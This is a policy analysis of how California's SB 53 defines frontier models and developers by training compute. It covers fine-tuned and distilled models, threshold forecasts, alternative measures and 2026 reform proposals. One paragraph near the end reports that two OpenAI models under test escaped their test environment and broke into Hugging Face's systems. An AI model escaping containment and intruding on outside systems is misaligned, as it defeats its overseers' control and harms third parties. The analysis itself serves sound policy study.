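This rule is harder to apply when one company trains a model and another fine-tunes it. Curl (2025) argued in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* that a company fine-tuning an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, seems to have to include the compute that the original developer used. He gave the example of Airbnb, which makes extensive use of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned a large enough Qwen model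 for customer service, it might technically become a frontier developer, and its revenue would put it in the upper tier. Airbnb might not be able to find out whether the law applied, because Alibaba had not disclosed how much compute it used.

Curl also warned that leaving out the original developer's compute would let companies that build AI products, such as Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI, fine-tune open-weight models and offer near-frontier capabilities with little oversight. He proposed a compromise that would count all of the compute but limit the term "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business, which would include Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. He conceded that this definition would have its own ambiguities.

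But Curl does not discuss the clause requiring that the person "has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount of compute. It seems to exclude Airbnb already. The total for the fine-tuned model may be above 10^26, which makes it a frontier model, but Airbnb itself would have used only a tiny part of that. On this reading, the law applies as follows:

| Compute used by the original developer | Compute used by the fine-tuner | Is the result a frontier model? | Is the fine-tuner a frontier developer? |
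|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | 10^23 | Yes | No |
| 2 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 2 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 8 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |

In the second row, SB 1047 would have made the fine-tuner a developer with its own duties if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. The last row shows a gap in SB 53. The two companies have together produced a frontier model, but neither is a frontier developer because neither has used 10^26 operations. SB 53 lacks SB 1047's rule on groups acting in concert, which might have closed this gap if the companies were cooperating.

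A court could reject this reading, because the clause refers to the "technical specifications" for a frontier model. Those include the rule on adding up compute, so the court could decide that the original developer's operations count for the fine-tuner too. Legislators may also have added the clause mainly to deal with unfinished training runs, which would explain the words "intends to use". But it would be odd to say that Airbnb "has used" Alibaba's computation, and the words "has used" would be unnecessary if training a frontier model were enough by itself.

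Other descriptions of the law differ. The committee's September analysis describes a frontier developer as someone who trains or plans to train a frontier model and has access to the necessary compute. On this reading, the clause is a separate condition, but a weak one, because any rich company that can rent that much compute has access to it. WSGR Data Advisor's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025), a law firm's summary, refers to developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, which fits the narrower reading. The National Law Review applies the term "frontier developer" to any person who has trained or started to train a frontier model, without mentioning the clause. No court or state agency appears to have settled the question.

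If the narrower reading is right, Curl has little reason to worry about Airbnb but more reason to worry about companies that build products on open-weight models. His middle path would then extend the law to more companies, because it would include the original developer's compute in the total for any fine-tuner with a substantial AI business.

### Distilled models

Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 5 × 10^26 operations, then uses its outputs to train a student with 2 × 10^25. The student has its own weights and training run, so it does not seem to be a modification of the teacher. If it is not, only the student's 2 × 10^25 operations count towards its total, and it is not a frontier model.

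If one company trained both models, it is still a frontier developer because of the teacher. A large developer would have to include the teacher in its safety framework and send the state summaries of any assessments of the risks from using the teacher internally, even if it never released the model. It could release the student without the report that SB 53 requires for a frontier model. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report safety incidents involving smaller models like the student. A different company that trained only the student would have no duties under SB 53.

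The answer might change if the developer made the student by removing parts of the teacher and training what was left. That looks more like a material modification of an existing model, and if it is, the teacher's 5 × 10^26 operations would count.

Curl suggested that officials may need to count the teacher model's compute in every case, because a developer could otherwise put frontier abilities into a model the law does not cover. He acknowledged that this would be hard when another company owns the teacher and does not disclose its compute.

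### How the definitions can change

Under section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code, which SB 53 added, the Department of Technology must make yearly recommendations on the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The first are due by 1 January 2027. The three terms are meant to cover, respectively, models at the frontier, developers who are themselves at the frontier, and developers that are "well-resourced". Curl wrote that the department "can update this definition", but it can only advise the Legislature, so his middle path would need a new statute.

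The version of SB 53 before the committee in July 2025 would have let the Attorney General redefine a "large developer" by regulation from 2027, much as SB 1047 would have let a state agency change its compute thresholds. According to the committee's July analysis, the Attorney General could have used a test based on a model's capabilities or a developer's finances instead of compute. The Attorney General could not have included less well-resourced developers, or those well behind the frontier, without further legislation. Wiener removed the power in the amendments of 5 September, another change that the committee attributed to opposition concerns.

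The Department of Technology must take five factors into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules, following any definition in federal law or regulation as far as it suits SB 53's purposes;
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies;
- whether developers can tell before training or releasing a model that the law will apply to them;
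- how simple it is to determine who is covered; and
- whether outsiders can verify the answer.

The current tests are fairly simple and fairly easy to apply early, at least for a company that trains its own models. They are harder for outsiders to verify, since developers seldom publish their training compute and private companies need not publish their revenue. Curl's proposals would make verification harder still, because officials would have to decide what counts as a substantial AI business and trace the compute behind other companies' models. The committee thought the department could go further and recommend criteria based on capabilities. Those might identify dangerous models more directly, but they would be harder to apply early.

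The California Department of Technology invited anyone to comment on each of the three definitions through an online form and said that it would review only comments received before 1 June 2026. It warned that it might publish all the responses with respondents' names, but it does not appear to have done so. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an online record of reports that agencies owe, showed no filing in August 2026. As of early December, neither the first report nor any amendment to the definitions appears to have been published.

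Other proposals could overtake the department's review. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, treats which companies SB 53 should cover as one of the main choices in implementing the law. On 18 November Newsom released separate recommendations from the state's Government Operations Agency, including baseline safety standards that "all AI companies must follow", according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If the Legislature took that phrase literally, the new standards would apply to developers regardless of their compute or revenue.

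## Whether the thresholds pick out the right models, now and later

The case for regulating AI models by their training compute has four steps:

1. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable.
2. More capable models can do more harm, through misuse or malfunction.
3. A developer can work out a model's training compute cheaply, and can estimate it before training begins.
4. Compute is therefore a good first filter for choosing which models to examine closely.

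Heim and Koessler make the strongest version of this case. They add that compute thresholds are hard to evade, because a developer that stays under one by using less compute with the same methods will usually get a weaker model, which is less of a concern. But they call compute a crude proxy for capability and "an even cruder proxy" for the risk of large-scale harm, so they would use it only as a first filter.

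### Whether compute tracks capability

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker disputes the first step. She gives examples of small models that beat much larger ones, such as Aya 23 8B, which easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5 percent as many parameters. She credits better data and training methods. She also argues that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so nobody can tell whether 10^26 is the right number.

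She mostly compares older models with newer ones, and she measures them by parameter count, although a small model can use a lot of compute if it trains on a lot of data. Her comparisons are good evidence that methods improve and that a fixed threshold will go out of date, but weaker evidence against the first step, because a developer with today's methods can still get a better model by using more compute.

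Epoch AI, writing in 2025 with a policy newsletter from Google DeepMind, raised a different problem, which is that some kinds of training improve a model much more per operation than others. Reasoning training, which often uses reinforcement learning, teaches a model to work through hard problems at length. OpenAI's o1 was probably GPT-4o with this extra training, which likely took less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. GPT-4o scored 48 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and o1 scored 77 percent. Some of that gain came from letting o1 reason for longer when answering. Epoch AI estimated that using the same compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

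SB 53 includes reinforcement learning in its compute total, but counts every operation equally. If a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and then adds 10^25 operations of reasoning training, the total is 6 × 10^25, however much the model improves.

Developers also spend compute in ways that the usual totals leave out. Epoch AI gives three examples:

- **Distillation.** DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities with about 3 percent of the training compute.
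- **Synthetic data.** Microsoft used a stronger model to write training text for phi-4, and the writing took about a quarter as much compute as phi-4's pre-training budget.
- **Reward models.** These are separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning, and developers have to train and run them too.

SB 53's definition mentions none of the three. The European Union's AI Act does count the generation of synthetic data.

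A model can also become more capable after training. Epoch AI's example is Claude Code, which gives Anthropic's Claude models access to programming tools. Users can also increase inference compute, the computation used to run a model, so that it can generate longer reasoning or try a problem many times.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* responds to several of these problems by proposing corrections to the total:

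| Technique | Proposed correction |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Count it once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute |
| Distillation and similar reuse of a model | Allow for a saving of up to about tenfold |
| Enlarging a trained model and training it further | Allow for a saving of 20 to 76 percent |
| Extra inference compute | Allow for a roughly hundredfold saving in training when inference compute rises 100- to 1,000-fold |

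Under the second correction, a distilled model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could count as having used 2 × 10^26 and so exceed the threshold. The corrections make the rule harder to evade but also harder to apply. An enlarged model that used 5 × 10^25 operations counts as about 6 × 10^25 if the saving is 20 percent and about 2 × 10^26 if it is 76 percent, so a developer and a regulator could easily disagree about whether the law applies. The correction for inference is harder still to apply, because a developer that publishes its model's weights cannot know how much compute other people will use to run it.

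Despite its criticisms, Epoch AI thinks compute can still help identify models that deserve scrutiny. Developers decide roughly how much to use in advance, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and the figures can be compared between companies. Epoch AI also expected the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing in the models with the most compute, though Anthropic's recent disclosures, discussed below, cast some doubt on that.

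### Whether capability tracks danger

In his September 2024 veto message, Newsom mostly attacked the second step. He warned that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the ones SB 1047 covered, or more so, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He wanted lawmakers to consider whether to evaluate "the system's actual risks" instead of the cost and number of computations (quoted in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*). According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he also complained that the bill set strict standards by size without properly considering whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

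One objection to SB 1047 was that it would burden developers of large models that do harmless work. SB 53 largely answers it, since most of its duties are to publish and report information. The other objection was that SB 1047 would miss small dangerous models. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, has the same gap. It sets its compute threshold at the same number of operations and probably leaves out specialized biological models.

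Heim and Koessler accept that some models with little compute could pose significant risks, and they look to other regulations to address those risks. That is a fair answer if those regulations exist. In SB 53, whose text AGORA reproduces, the Legislature conceded that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, and that new legislation might then be necessary.

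Hooker points out that some harms grow with scale far below 10^25 operations. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text, and they memorize more of their training data, which can expose private information. SB 53 does not try to address these harms, so her point supports passing additional laws more than it supports moving a threshold meant for catastrophes.

### Larger training runs and better methods

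A fixed threshold covers more models as companies spend more on compute. Better methods reduce the number covered by letting developers build equally capable models with fewer operations. If better methods halved the necessary compute every year, a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations in 2024 would take 5 × 10^25 in 2026, half the SB 53 threshold. Both changes can happen together, so the law could cover a growing number of models and still miss some of the most capable ones.

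*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, the April 2025 forecast, estimated the effect of larger training runs. It used data on 296 notable models from 2017 to 2023 and made four main assumptions:

- The total compute available for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is an average of two estimates, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, with three times as much weight on the lower one.
- Training released models takes 40 percent of that total in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.
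- The largest model each year uses between 5 and 50 percent of the training compute.
- Developers divide compute between large and small models much as they did in the past. In 2023, about 90 percent went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

The forecast then filled each size range with simulated models until it had used up the compute for that range, and counted the results:

| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast | 90 percent interval |
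|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | About 30 | 165 by the end of 2028 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 operations | 2 | 81 by the end of 2028 | 45–148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest model so far | Not given | 14–16 new models a year | 6–35 |

The forecast may be too low, especially for smaller models, because its data include only models that were notable in some way, such as being widely used or expensive to train. It may also overstate how many models the law would cover, because it includes models that developers release only in other countries. Epoch AI later projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

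The known count is far below that projection. CSIS reported that Epoch AI was tracking only three such models in May 2026, which is somewhat of an undercount because developers seldom publish the figures. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 passed the threshold in February 2025. A Brookings explainer on SB 53 is therefore wrong to say that no current model meets the threshold, which it places several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the current generation.

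Anthropic gave another reason for the low count in December 2026. It said that most of the Claude models it had released that year used no more than 10^26 operations, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", and that many used considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, contains these statements and adds that the figures include reinforcement learning and other later training. One commenter thought that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, had probably passed 10^26, but that several versions of Opus, the tier below, had not.

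This is the best evidence so far that the threshold misses important models. SB 53 does not require a published report for a new model at or below 10^26 operations, even if it is among the most capable in the world. The law's count could be higher for some Claude models if they build on earlier ones whose compute Anthropic left out. But if Anthropic's figures match the legal definition, these models are not frontier models under SB 53.

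Anthropic itself is probably still a large frontier developer, because a company needs only one model above the threshold to qualify. The compute test may therefore be better at identifying the leading companies than at identifying all their leading models. If Anthropic had no model above the threshold and was not training one, SB 53 would not apply to it.

### Changing the number or the measure

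Heim and Koessler give much the same reasons as the Assembly committee did for lowering or raising a fixed threshold. They add that cheaper computing might bring too many small developers under the law, which would be a reason to raise the threshold.

The Anthropic figures support a lower compute threshold for SB 53. Lowering it would also burden start-ups less than it would have under SB 1047, because those in SB 53's lower tier have only the basic duties. But a threshold of 10^25 operations would cover many more models, as the April 2025 count shows, and better methods would eventually make that threshold too high as well.

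A law could cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run. The forecast suggests that this would keep the number of new models covered fairly steady, which would help a regulator with a fixed staff. Hooker similarly recommends a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year.

One drawback of tying the threshold to the largest training run is that models could leave the law's scope without becoming any safer. Suppose the threshold were a tenth of the largest run. If that run used 10^27 operations, the threshold would be 10^26, and a model trained with 5 × 10^26 would be covered. If another company then used 10^28, the threshold would rise to 10^27 and the same kind of model would be exempt. Developers would also find it hard to plan, since the threshold would depend on their competitors' training runs, which are often secret.

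Heim and Koessler would test what a model can do only at the second stage, because such tests come too late to serve as a first filter. They also suggest combining compute with the number of users, to catch the most widely used models. Hooker would use an index of several measures instead of compute alone.

In September 2026, OpenAI called for "capability-based" national requirements, according to Xinhua. Writing capability tests into law is the difficult part. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed one frontier developer's regulatory proposals and found that they contained much more about overriding state laws than about measurement methods or threshold definitions.

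AI companies have also discussed limits based on pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before its later training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Each company would agree not to go below a given loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss reflects better methods as well as more compute, so this limit would account for gains from better methods, which a compute threshold misses. But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that pre-training loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, so the limit would miss the large gains that reasoning training can bring.

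**Tests of the company.** Epoch AI suggests that governments could regulate organizations and so avoid arguments about which operations count. SB 53 does this in part, through its revenue test. A proposed state ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists several other signs of a major AI company:

- a valuation above $10 billion, with AI a substantial part of the business;
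- more than $1 billion raised for AI development;
- more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development;
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI products;
- more than 500 employees working on AI;
- training with more than 10^26 operations, or another number set by a commission.

The initiative has a separate requirement about the capability of a company's systems. Its spending and fundraising tests could cover a well-funded start-up with few customers, which SB 53 puts in its lower tier. None of the financial tests would cover a small company with an unusually dangerous model.

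*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by Newsom's working group, favored combining measures. The group considered measures based on the developer, the cost of training, the model's abilities and the model's effects on the world. It regarded compute as the most attractive cost-based measure, but thought it usually works best alongside others. It also advised policymakers to ensure that the measure itself could be replaced and the number changed.

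Only the Legislature can change SB 53's definitions, whereas SB 1047 would have let an agency change the number of operations. An agency can usually act faster, which matters because Anthropic's figures became public less than a year after SB 53 took effect. But when the Legislature makes a change, companies can see it coming and argue against it in public. A law could give an agency limited powers, such as lowering the threshold within a stated range or adding a particular model after testing it.

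### Other laws and the 2026 proposals

The EU AI Act comes close to that arrangement. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. The European Commission can change the threshold as technology develops and can also designate a model on other grounds. Claude models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations would meet the EU's compute threshold but not California's.

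New York's RAISE Act, as its legislature passed it in June 2025, combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a compute cost of more than $100 million, as SB 1047 had. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million, a case that SB 53 does not address. Later amendments aligned the act with SB 53's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Illinois has also adopted a framework inspired by SB 53, according to *Trust but Verify*, so any weakness in California's definitions may now affect other states.

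Several proposals from 2026 would extend SB 53 without relying on a new compute threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI asked California in August to apply the law to frontier models during training and evaluation. In July, two models that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident did not trigger SB 53's disclosure rules. A lower compute threshold alone would not have fixed this, because the problem was which events a developer had to report.

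The California governor's November recommendations include independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. They would also let the state cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI without human input. Whether the state could impose this cap would depend on what a company does with its models, and a company could use a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations for this purpose. *Trust but Verify* likewise calls on California to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, and to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

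The newest proposal, a California bill called the Assure Act, would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies. It would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models, according to Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*.
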